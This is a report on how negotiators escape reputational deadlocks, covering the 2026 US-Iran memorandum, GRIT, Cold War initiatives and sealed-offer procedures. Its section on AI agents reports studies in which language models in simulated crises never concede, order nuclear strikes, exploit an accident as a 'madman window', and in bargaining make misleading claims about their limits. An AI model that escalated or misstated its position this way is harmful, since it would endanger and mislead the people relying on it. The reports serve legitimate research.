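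The memorandum's text was not secret, unlike Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles. American officials read it aloud to reporters, although Iran had not yet officially released it, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S.* Both presidents presented it as an achievement. Donald Trump congratulated everyone and announced that the strait was open, while Masoud Pezeshkian called it a "historic document" and spoke of peace through mutual respect. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, gave his permission but said he had held a different view, and warned that future meetings would not mean accepting the enemy's position. This gave him some protection if the deal went badly.

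Accounts of the terms differed too. The Arms Control Association reported an American commitment to "terminate all types of sanctions", but AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) cited American officials as saying the draft would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two accounts may describe different stages, with sanctions waived first and terminated under a final deal. Even so, each government could emphasize the part that suited its own public.

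The clause on the strait caused the first dispute. The memorandum reopened the strait at once and left Iran and Oman to "define the future administration and maritime services" there. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), in *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, US, Iran further apart*, Iran insisted that ships use a northern lane on its own side, while the United States backed a southern lane off Oman. About two weeks after the June announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and launched strikes in response. Negotiators met in Doha at the end of the month but spent their time on matters they had "supposedly resolved two weeks ago", according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

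Iran then shut the strait again. The United States bombed Iran for more than ten days in a row and restored its naval blockade, and Iran hit American bases in Jordan, Kuwait and Bahrain. Xinhua reported that both governments at one point declared the memorandum void. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*, a Saudi channel reported that afternoon that the two sides had agreed to an extension. If they did, the extension did not end the standoff.

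Pakistan and Qatar kept carrying messages. In September Iran sent the United States a list of conditions through a Qatari mediator in New York, according to a Reuters report in the Gulf Times, *Iran says it conveyed conditions to US through Qatari mediator* (2026). In late October there were reports of a Qatari-mediated draft deal. But on 24 November Iran ordered the strait closed further, while Qatar's prime minister pressed American leaders to restart the talks, Euronews reported in *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026). By then the memorandum had produced neither a lasting ceasefire nor an open strait.

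Vague wording helped start the new clashes, but it may not explain why they continued. An analyst quoted by Xinhua thought that neither side could back down over the strait, because it gave Iran security and bargaining power, and Trump faced a backlash at home if he accepted Iran's terms just before the midterm elections. The memorandum had briefly got around a similar deadlock. A precise clause about shipping lanes might have failed in June for the same reasons, and the war would then have continued without a pause.

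### What makes vagueness less dangerous

An agreement can name a body to decide what a disputed clause means. Such bodies have a discouraging record, mostly because they have lacked the power to decide. Northern Ireland's commission could verify that weapons were gone but could not rule on who should sit in government, and Sierra Leone's commission could do very little. Park found that ceasefires with joint committees were no more durable than others. Of those with committees, 90 percent broke down, half of them within 11 days. A committee that needs both sides' consent will usually deadlock over the same words as the negotiators. An independent member with a deciding vote could prevent this and give leaders some of the political cover that a court ruling provides. But parties who chose vague wording to avoid settling a question may not want to give anyone else the power to settle it.

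They can also set a date for returning to the issue. Both publics then know that the question is still open, so they have less reason to feel cheated later. But the Belfast Agreement's two years and the memorandum's 60 days both ran out with the main dispute unresolved, and Park's results suggest that planned talks may even encourage fighting beforehand. Setting a date is likely to work better if the agreement also specifies what happens when that date passes.

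The most important safeguard is probably a rule about what each side may do in the meantime. If either can gain by acting first on its own reading, both have a reason to act, even if both would rather wait. Iran and the United States both had forces near the strait, so either could immediately try to impose its preferred lane. Trimble and the IRA could block each other's plans, but neither could impose a final answer, so their dispute mostly led to suspensions and resignations.

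The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that an agreement can be vague about the final answer but precise about what happens in the meantime. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, some of them overlapping, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims. The treaty left every country's position as it was, banned new claims and military bases, and provided that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a claim. A government could therefore let a rival build a research station on territory the government claimed without weakening its own position. The arrangement has lasted for more than sixty years, though it helped that almost nobody lived there and the land had little immediate value.

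A similar rule for the Strait of Hormuz might have let ships use either lane until Iran and Oman agreed on how to administer the strait, and stated that this use would not affect anyone's rights. Iran might have refused, because control over shipping was its main source of pressure. But the mediators would then have learned, before anyone signed, that the two sides still disagreed on how to reopen the strait.

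## Can one side make the first concession without looking weak?

In 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on very little, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension without an agreement. One side announces a policy of reducing tension, makes a series of small concessions on its own, and invites the other to respond. Osgood described the method as "an arms race in reverse" and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

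### Osgood's rules

Osgood set out his rules in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes several of them. The side that moves first must say publicly that it has a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It must also announce each step before taking it and explicitly invite some response. Before each announcement, the opponent should be unable to predict what the step will concern or when it will come. Unpredictability matters because an opponent that sees a concession coming can demand it first and then claim to have forced it.

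Each step has to be small. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. The initiator takes bigger risks only as the opponent reciprocates. It also mixes cultural, scientific, economic and legal gestures with military ones, so that it doesn't keep weakening itself in the same area.

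The initiator then does what it announced, on time, whether or not the opponent has replied. *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) describes the initiator as urging the other side to "do likewise" without insisting on it. This also helps the opponent save face, because a government can present its response to a gesture as its own idea, whereas meeting a demand may make it look weak.

Osgood wanted the steps to continue for a long time without a response, even if tension rose elsewhere, because a suspicious opponent will probably take the first few for a trick. The initiator keeps its power to retaliate throughout. If the opponent exploits a concession, the initiator resists firmly enough to undo the gain, then returns to the policy. In 1980 Osgood published a longer list of ten criteria, which the arms-control researcher Sarah Bidgood says put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator.

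The small steps limit how much a government can lose if the attempt fails. Suppose it plans ten steps and loses 2 points with each. If it takes three steps and gets nothing back, it has lost 6 points, well under the 15 that each side would lose by fighting in the report's opening example.

### Why an announced series looks less like a retreat

When a government gives way after a threat, observers will naturally assume the threat worked. If the government published its plan before the threat, they have another explanation. The side that moves first also chooses what to concede, so it can usually avoid giving up positions it has publicly sworn to hold.

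In the earlier example about mediators, an unprompted concession raised a rival's estimate that a party is weak from 50 to 80 percent. If 50 percent of weak governments and 40 percent of firm ones would make the same concession as part of an announced series, the estimate rises only to about 56 percent (50/90). If the reputational penalty shrinks in proportion to the rise in the estimate, it falls from 20 points to about 4. Adding the other side's penalty of 20 brings the total to about 24, which is less than the 30 points the two sides would lose by fighting, so a settlement is possible.

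Announcing the series also reverses the usual audience cost, which penalizes leaders for conceding after they have publicly promised to hold out. Once a leader has publicly promised concessions, the penalty comes from abandoning them, and the leader can tell hawks at home that stopping now would break the country's word.

This works only if firm governments adopt such policies too. If only weak ones did, rivals would treat the announcement itself as a sign of weakness, as they might an offer to link issues. An announcement made just after an ultimatum would probably convince nobody.

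### Laboratory tests

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold spent years testing GRIT in laboratory games built on the prisoner's dilemma. He found that people cooperated more with a partner who followed GRIT.

Lindskold and his colleagues reported further experiments in 1986 that tested the parts of the strategy separately. The opening general announcement was necessary and sufficient to produce the extra cooperation, while announcing single acts in advance had no effect.

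This fits the idea that a declared policy changes how people interpret the concessions that follow. It also suggests that Osgood asked for more publicity than the method needs. A government might do better to announce the policy once and then act, since every further announcement gives opponents at home another chance to attack it. But players in a laboratory game see the other side's move as soon as the round ends, while a foreign government has to find out whether a promised withdrawal has happened, which is easier if the announcement included a place and a date.

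The experiments measured how much people cooperated, which is only indirect evidence of how weak they thought the other side was. A player might cooperate because the announcement made the partner seem trustworthy, or because it explained what the partner was trying to do. The players also had no allies or voters to answer to.

### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the missile crisis, Kennedy gave a speech at American University. He called on Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He also made a concession, saying that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained too (transcript, *American University Commencement*, 1963).

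Khrushchev responded five days later by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union stopped opposing a plan to send observers to the war in Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. In about six weeks they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, so the first concession evidently had not ruined Kennedy at home.

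In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this exchange as a test of the theory behind GRIT. He found that most of the gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily, and that the Soviet Union matched them without taking advantage. He wrote that the exchange stalled that autumn because hopes for further measures were too high for the administration's comfort, West Germany objected "more and more bitterly", and an election year was approaching.

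Etzioni noticed another problem, which Osgood's critics had not predicted. They had warned that the Soviet Union would accept the concessions and give nothing back, but it reciprocated and then offered concessions of its own. If Kennedy ignored these offers, he would spoil the mood he had created, but if he answered all of them, he "could lose control of the experiment". The side that moves first chooses the opening steps, but it can't choose every subject once the opponent starts making offers.

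In the months after the test ban treaty, both governments announced cuts in their production of nuclear explosive material and in their military spending, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. None of these steps came from detailed negotiations, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on relations with Russia.

### What else could explain the thaw?

Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Belfer Center says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in guides to Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but that doesn't show that Kennedy read it. If Bundy was right, Kennedy announced a change of attitude and one concession, and then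 improvised. This is closer to the single general announcement that worked in Lindskold's experiments than to an announced series of initiatives.

Kennedy gave the speech after private contact with Khrushchev. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between them, had met Khrushchev in April and told Kennedy that his tepid response so far had frustrated the Soviet leader. Kennedy asked how he could reassure Khrushchev, and Cousins urged him to make a stirring speech and supplied a draft, according to American University. Kennedy therefore had good reason to expect a friendly answer, which made his position safer than that of Osgood's initiator. The private messages may have produced part of the effect that Osgood's theory attributes to the public gesture.

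Khrushchev also had his own reasons. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and better relations with the United States became more valuable as the Soviet Union's quarrel with China turned into an open break. Both governments also gave up little with their early gestures, because the United States had finished its last series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and both countries were coming to rely on missiles more than bombers. We can't tell how many of these steps either government would have taken anyway.

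Even if the rival explanations are right, the speech could still have helped. Both leaders had wanted a test ban for some time without getting one. The speech let Khrushchev respond to a public gesture from the American president instead of conceding in negotiations, and he responded within days.

### Would a hostile government do the same?

A gesture that risks little is weak reassurance, because a hostile government could make it too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) states formally that a gesture can reassure the other side when trustworthy governments are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The gesture must be risky enough that an untrustworthy government would not make it, but not so risky that a trustworthy one would also refuse.

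For example, suppose that a peaceful government loses 1 point for each missile it scraps, and a hostile one loses 2 because it had plans for the missiles. If the gesture succeeds, the other side relaxes its defences, and either kind of government gains 30 points. Both kinds would scrap 10 missiles, since the peaceful one would come out 20 points ahead and the hostile one 10 ahead, so scrapping 10 doesn't show which kind a government is. Only a peaceful government would scrap 20, because it would still gain 10 points while a hostile one would lose 10. Neither would scrap more than 30. In this example, a gesture reassures the other side only if it involves between 15 and 30 missiles.

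This is awkward for GRIT, whose first steps are supposed to be small. A government that scraps two missiles at a time has proved almost nothing after the first step. After the eighth it has scrapped 16, and a hostile government would have lost more by doing that than it could gain. So the full series can reassure the opponent, provided the opponent waits for about eight steps before relaxing its defences. The initiator would have to take seven steps with little to show for them, while its critics asked why it was disarming alone. This is a better reason for Osgood's rule about persistence than patience for its own sake. If the opponent answers each step as it comes, each answer may make the next step worthwhile even for a hostile government.

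Bidgood cites a related objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who argues that GRIT cannot ensure a party that behaves well on small matters will still do so when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are higher.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory players. The results strongly supported the model's predictions about the direction of the effects, but were less clear about how often people would cooperate.

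Kydd applies his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and two of Gorbachev's gestures show why larger ones are more convincing. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed a round of tests and lost little by stopping. He repeatedly extended the halt until early 1987, but the United States kept testing. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was much harder to dismiss, because a government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions. But the Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and a hostile government that had run out of money might also have cut its army.

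### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. By comparison, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July.

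Bidgood counts this as GRIT, and the public announcement, the invitation and the quick reply all fit. But Bush began with thousands of weapons instead of the small trial step GRIT calls for, which by Kydd's reasoning should have made the gesture more convincing.

Bush's concession may not have needed to be very convincing. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Bush wanted its scattered short-range weapons collected before they ended up in several new countries, and Gorbachev had just as much reason to secure them. The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose. If used, many would have exploded in Germany or in countries that had just left the Soviet alliance. Each government might eventually have withdrawn its weapons even if the other hadn't, though probably more slowly.

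These quick, unilateral promises gave neither side a right to inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia, which inherited the Soviet pledges, had carried out all of them. A government can also drop a unilateral promise more easily than a treaty, which is one reason it can make such a promise so quickly.

Kennedy and Bush were both well placed to go first. Kennedy had recently appeared to face down Khrushchev over Cuba, and Bush's rival was collapsing, so few people could think either had acted out of fear. A party in a reputational deadlock is usually in a worse position, because an opponent is pressing it and an audience is watching to see if it gives way. Gorbachev's position was closer to this, since he led the weaker side and made most of the early moves. He persuaded many of his foreign opponents, but some officers and party officials at home thought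 he was surrendering. Several of the most senior joined the attempt to remove him, although its immediate trigger was a treaty that would have weakened Moscow's control over the Soviet republics.

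## Do today's AI agents concede when a way out is offered?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the large language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, whereas Kennedy and Gorbachev both found ways to give ground. When AI agents bargain over goods, however, they almost always reach a deal, and some give away more than they need to.

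### Twenty-one games without a concession

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. One state, Alpha, had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other, Beta, had a much larger army. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models saw only written descriptions of the options, not the scores Payne gave them, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

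Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that models "would reduce violence levels, but never actually give ground". The mildest action any model chose was "Return to Start Line", which scored zero and made up about 7 percent of choices.

Many of the reasons the models wrote out concerned reputation. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini argued that anything less than a nuclear threat would show the opponent that "their brinkmanship is working". Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

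### What Payne told the models about backing down

The study's appendices suggest a simpler explanation. Payne described Alpha's leader to the models as "image-conscious" and worried about "appearing weak", and Beta's as having staked his reputation on challenging the established order. In one scenario, allies had announced that they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. In another, Payne told the model playing the declining power that "backing down triggers a cascade of challenges globally" and that defeat would "signal terminal decline". Claude, in that role, was largely repeating its instructions when it wrote that looking weak would "signal terminal decline and invite challenges worldwide".

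Other scenarios made losing even worse. In a race for minerals, the side with more territory at the deadline took everything, and in a fight for survival, the losing leaders faced prison or execution.

Payne answers the objection that he primed the models by saying that the same instructions produced very different play. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. This shows that the instructions didn't determine everything. But the warnings that all the models received might explain why none of them conceded, which differences between the models can't.

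### How the scoring affected concessions

Territory shifted each turn towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive action, in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game outright. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so a model that conceded moved closer to defeat. The game therefore had no bargaining range and could not produce a reputational deadlock.

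The scoring still doesn't fully explain the result. When an opponent waged all-out conventional war, which scored 100 points, returning to the start line left a gap of 100 and the mildest concession left one of 105. The concession would have lost only about 5 percent more territory than returning to the start line, yet the models never chose it, while they returned to the start line 45 times.

The labels may have mattered here. "Return to Start Line" meant moving all forces back to their positions before the crisis, which could require a side to give up everything it had gained. "Minimal Concession" meant only symbolic gestures of restraint. Payne's scale would count Argentina and Chile's 1979 promise to return their forces to earlier positions as conceding nothing. But Claude once returned to the start line on the first turn, when it had nothing to give up. Counting choices by their labels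 is therefore a rough way to measure whether a model yields.

The sample is also small. Even if one game in ten normally included a concession, there would be about an 11 percent chance of seeing none in 21 games.

### No private way out

All eight concessions available to the models were unilateral, and the opponent would have seen any of them. The models had no mediator, no private channel and no means of signing an agreement. One option included proposing a ceasefire, but the opponent could respond only by choosing a milder action of its own. Payne therefore tested whether models would back down openly, which Kennedy also avoided doing in 1962. Payne had told the models that backing down openly would be disastrous.

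Accidents gave the models the closest thing to a face-saving exit. On 46 turns, the simulation randomly replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only that model what had happened. The model could have announced the mistake and pulled back without seeming to yield to pressure. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider this, but none did. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had given it a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it unpredictable. Having an excuse was therefore not enough to make the models back down, though an opponent might not have believed it.

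### How much the framing matters

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

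When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When its country was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

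Most of these runs tested restraint rather than concession, since a model that did not launch a nuclear strike could still order a conventional attack. But in one scenario the model's country was sure to lose unless it launched, so holding back meant accepting defeat. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted defeat in 10 percent of the English runs and 57 percent of the Japanese ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 90 percent of the English runs. Some models will accept a loss, at least when the only alternative is a nuclear strike on a defenceless country.

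Newer models also respond to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated crisis over Greenland. It found that all eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, and that emphasizing law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. The size of such effects varies between models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), phrases that raised the stakes increased the share of answers in which DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or use from about 16 to 24 percent. Claude's share rose only from 9.6 to 10.7 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase.

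### Do messages help?

Payne's models could make public statements in every game, so his results can't show how communication affects play. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, compared games with and without communication. Two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the other attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games against a copy of itself under each set of rules.

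Without messages, 52 of 80 games ended in war. When the agents could post messages that both could read, 34 did. Games in which both sides attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. This looks like evidence that agents can talk each other out of striking first out of fear.

But most of the improvement came before either agent had read anything from the other. A message became visible only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the wars began in the first period, 51 without messages and 33 with them. Knowing that they would be able to communicate may have been enough to make the agents treat the game as a relationship worth preserving.

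Telling the agents how long a game could last had the opposite effect. Every game had a limit of ten periods, but the agents usually didn't know this. When Chupilkin told them, all 80 games ended in war. Many agents reasoned that cooperation would be pointless in the last period, and so in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

The agents in these games could only attack or hold back, so none had anything to concede. There was also no outside audience, so neither agent could use the messages to yield without others knowing.

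### Agents that give too much away

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models at bargaining over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a private maximum price, which was always above the seller's private minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

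The models reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of trials under every condition. This alone doesn't show that they conceded too readily, because any deal between their limits was better for both sides than none. The way they split the gains is better evidence. In some conditions, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range that contained its opponent's. The uninformed side took between 58 and 70 percent of the gains on average, even though the informed side should have had the advantage.

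For example, suppose a seller would accept $1.50 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay $2.50. An informed seller could hold out for a price near $2.50, but if the two divided the $1.00 gap as two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on average, the price would be about $1.79.

Uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the opponent's real limit in about two-thirds of trials. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything. They made misleading claims about their limits, but these claims did not get them a better price. The study covers only models bargaining with copies of themselves, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the same pattern. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained that model to maximize its own profit, it became a tougher and less honest bargainer. When both sides used a trained version, they closed fewer deals than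 before.

Agents also struggle to trade concessions across several issues, which package deals depend on. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty, with 100 trials in each condition. When only the seller was given a ranked list of what the other side wanted, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had such a list.

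Early on, the sellers understood the list and identified the buyer's priorities in their written reasoning, but they often met the buyer's wishes without getting enough in return. Making agents state what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues used two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, so stronger models may do better.

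In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

These agents took about three rounds on average, when ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25, so they were not simply quick to yield. The strongest models took longest. How the agents divided the profit depended mostly on the level of patience set in each side's prompt. This is partly sound bargaining, since a patient party can hold out longer, but it also lets a company make its agent more or less willing to concede by changing a number in its instructions.

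### The missing experiment

An AI agent's willingness to concede evidently depends heavily on how people frame the situation. But the crisis games and the bargaining studies differ in too many ways to show which part of the framing matters most. Payne's models faced rivals and allies who would punish weakness, and could gain territory only at each other's expense. The agents buying rice or cars had no audience, and both sides gained from a deal. League and Dawson ran their own wargame with AI players and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

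None of these studies ran the same crisis with and without a confidential way to concede. Researchers could run this test with the numbers from the report's opening example. A model that weighs those numbers correctly should refuse an even split in public and accept it in private.

The terms and wording of the concession should be the same in the public and private versions of the test, so that only its visibility changes. The private version could use a sealed-offer procedure or an AI mediator. Researchers should also run both versions without any warning about looking weak. If privacy makes models more willing to concede only when the warning is present, concern for reputation probably held them back. If they refuse even in private, their training is a more likely cause.

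The experiment would need current models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the ones Payne tested with stronger systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. It should also include games where the opponent can later reveal a private concession, as Khrushchev could have done, because an agent that ignores the risk of exposure would make such concessions too easily.

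## Can software reveal only that an agreement exists?

An agent willing to concede in private still needs a way to offer the concession without revealing this willingness to an opponent that refuses. In the simplest procedure, each party secretly answers yes or no to the same fixed proposal, such as an even split. A program then announces only whether both said yes.

| A's answer | B's answer | Announcement | What A learns | What B learns |
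|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both said yes | B accepts | A accepts |
| Yes | No | Not both | B refused | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Not both | Nothing | A refused |
| No | No | Not both | Nothing | Nothing |

A party that says no hears the same announcement whatever the other side answered, so it never learns whether the other side was ready to yield. A party that says yes learns if the other side refused, but in that case its own willingness stays secret.

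Human mediators have long been able to reveal that an agreement exists without using software. *Mediation* (Jarque, Ponsati and Sákovics, 2001) quotes John Dunlop, a former US secretary of labor, on mediators who get each side's acceptance separately and then tell both sides that "even if they do not know it, they have an agreement".

The answers have to be binding. Otherwise a party could say yes just to find out whether the other would yield, then withdraw and demand more.

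Even when answers are binding, a refusal can improve a party's reputation for firmness. Suppose that 80 percent of weak parties and 20 percent of firm ones would say yes, and that B thinks A is equally likely to be weak or firm. If B says yes and learns that A refused, B's estimate of the chance that A is weak falls from 50 to 20 percent. A weak party may therefore refuse a deal it likes to look firm in the next round.

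### Sealed offers in lawsuits

A fixed proposal is useless if one side can't accept it. *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1994) proposed a more flexible procedure for lawsuits. Each side gives a sealed figure to a neutral agent, such as a court clerk. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement halfway between the two figures. Otherwise the agent announces only that there is no settlement.

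In their main model, only the plaintiff knows how much harm it suffered. Suppose, for illustration, that a court would award the true damages, which are equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $200,000. Each side spends $5,000 on the early stages of the case and another $10,000 if it goes to trial. The defendant can make a final offer just before trial.

Without an escrow, plaintiffs with damages of up to $120,000 can't settle early. If they stay silent while others like them make demands, the defendant will assume that their damages are higher and later offer $130,000. That offer is worth $125,000 to them after the early costs, so they won't settle early for less. But a plaintiff that asks for $125,000 reveals that its damages are low. The defendant can then refuse, spend $5,000 and offer $110,000, which the plaintiff would accept to avoid a trial. The defendant will therefore pay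 no more than $115,000 to settle early.

An escrow prevents the defendant from exploiting the demand in this way, because the defendant never sees a demand that it doesn't meet. The defendant and the plaintiffs with damages of up to $120,000 can then submit $125,000 and settle at once. Each side's average legal costs fall from $13,000 to $10,000. This outcome isn't guaranteed. If each side expects the other to submit nothing, neither has a reason to submit a serious figure.

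Babcock and Landeo (*Settlement escrows*, 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory bargaining game. When one side had private information, adding an escrow significantly raised the settlement rate and brought settlements closer to the true damages.

Proposing an escrow may look weak, because parties with weak cases have the most to gain from one. Gertner and Miller therefore want courts to provide escrows routinely. A party that doesn't want to settle can submit an impossible figure. AI agents could avoid looking weak in this way if their negotiating protocol always began with a sealed round, so that neither had to ask for it.

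Software can already do the clerk's job in small cases. Law360's *Settlement of legal dispute using B.C.-produced robot mediator called first ever* describes a British dispute over about £2,000 in unpaid course fees that had been in the courts for roughly three months. Mediation had failed, but the parties settled within an hour with the help of a program.

### What the settlement figure gives away

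Suppose a plaintiff demands 40, the defendant offers 60, and they settle at the midpoint, 50. The plaintiff knows its own figure was 10 below the midpoint, so the defendant's must have been 10 above. The defendant can work out the plaintiff's figure in the same way. Neither can use this knowledge in the case they have just settled, but if they meet again, the plaintiff may hold out for 60.

A fixed price reveals less. If the program checks only whether both sides accept 50, the plaintiff learns from a deal that the defendant would pay at least 50, but not how much more. A fixed price also removes a reason to exaggerate, because neither side's answer can change the price.

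Repeated runs can still reveal a party's limit. If answers weren't binding, an agent could say yes to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, then to 25 or 75 depending on the result. By halving the range each time, it would find the other side's limit to the nearest point in seven runs. Binding answers prevent this, but an agent could still start with its favorite figure and come down one point at a time. The first figure the other side accepted would then be close to that side's limit. An opponent that expects this will refuse figures it could accept and wait for better ones, as in ordinary haggling.

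A cap on attempts makes waiting less attractive, since the prospect of a second attempt gives both sides a reason to hold back in the first. Gertner and Miller recommend a single attempt unless the parties are likely to learn something new, as they do when they exchange evidence before a trial.

A program can block a second run, but two AI agents could easily start another copy. A cap on runs therefore works only if the agents can't easily open a new session, perhaps because the service that runs the protocol imposes a long wait or a large fee.

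### Concessions that only an intermediary sees

Jarque and colleagues studied negotiations in which each side privately tells an intermediary what it would accept. Each side can concede more at any time but can never take a concession back. The intermediary does nothing until the offers are compatible, then announces the deal. Delay reduces what a deal is worth to both sides, which gives them a reason to concede.

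Their paper compares this with an earlier model by Ponsatí, in which the parties bargain face to face and can choose a deal that favors either side or a compromise. If the parties respond only to the current offers and their beliefs about each other, nobody proposes the compromise, because that would reveal weakness, and each waits for the other to give in completely. An intermediary makes compromise possible, as long as not too many parties are incapable of conceding. But the standoff remains possible, since a party gains nothing by offering a compromise if its opponent will never offer one.

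Offering more possible compromises can lower the parties' joint welfare. In one calculation, where the whole prize is worth 1, joint welfare was 0.034 when the parties could use only the two extreme deals, which split the prize 75–25 or 25–75. It rose to 0.095 when they could also split the prize evenly, but fell to 0.063 with three possible compromises and back to 0.034 with seven. Extra options let more pairs eventually reach a deal, but they also slow each side's concessions, and delay is wasteful. The best number of compromises depends on how the parties' limits are distributed, so one won't always be best.

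### The cost of private limits

Keeping offers secret doesn't stop the parties from misstating what they would accept. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no general solution. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves, when either might value it more. No voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade whenever both would gain, unless someone else puts in money.

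For example, suppose a buyer and a seller make sealed offers, with the price set halfway between them, and each side's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Asking for more than the item is worth to the seller gets the seller a better price if the deal goes through. In the standard equilibrium, sellers ask for two-thirds of their value plus 25, and buyers offer two-thirds of theirs plus about 8. A seller who values the item at 40 therefore asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48. They miss a deal that would have made them 20 points better off between them.

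In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. The chance of that is

½ × (¾)² = 9/32,

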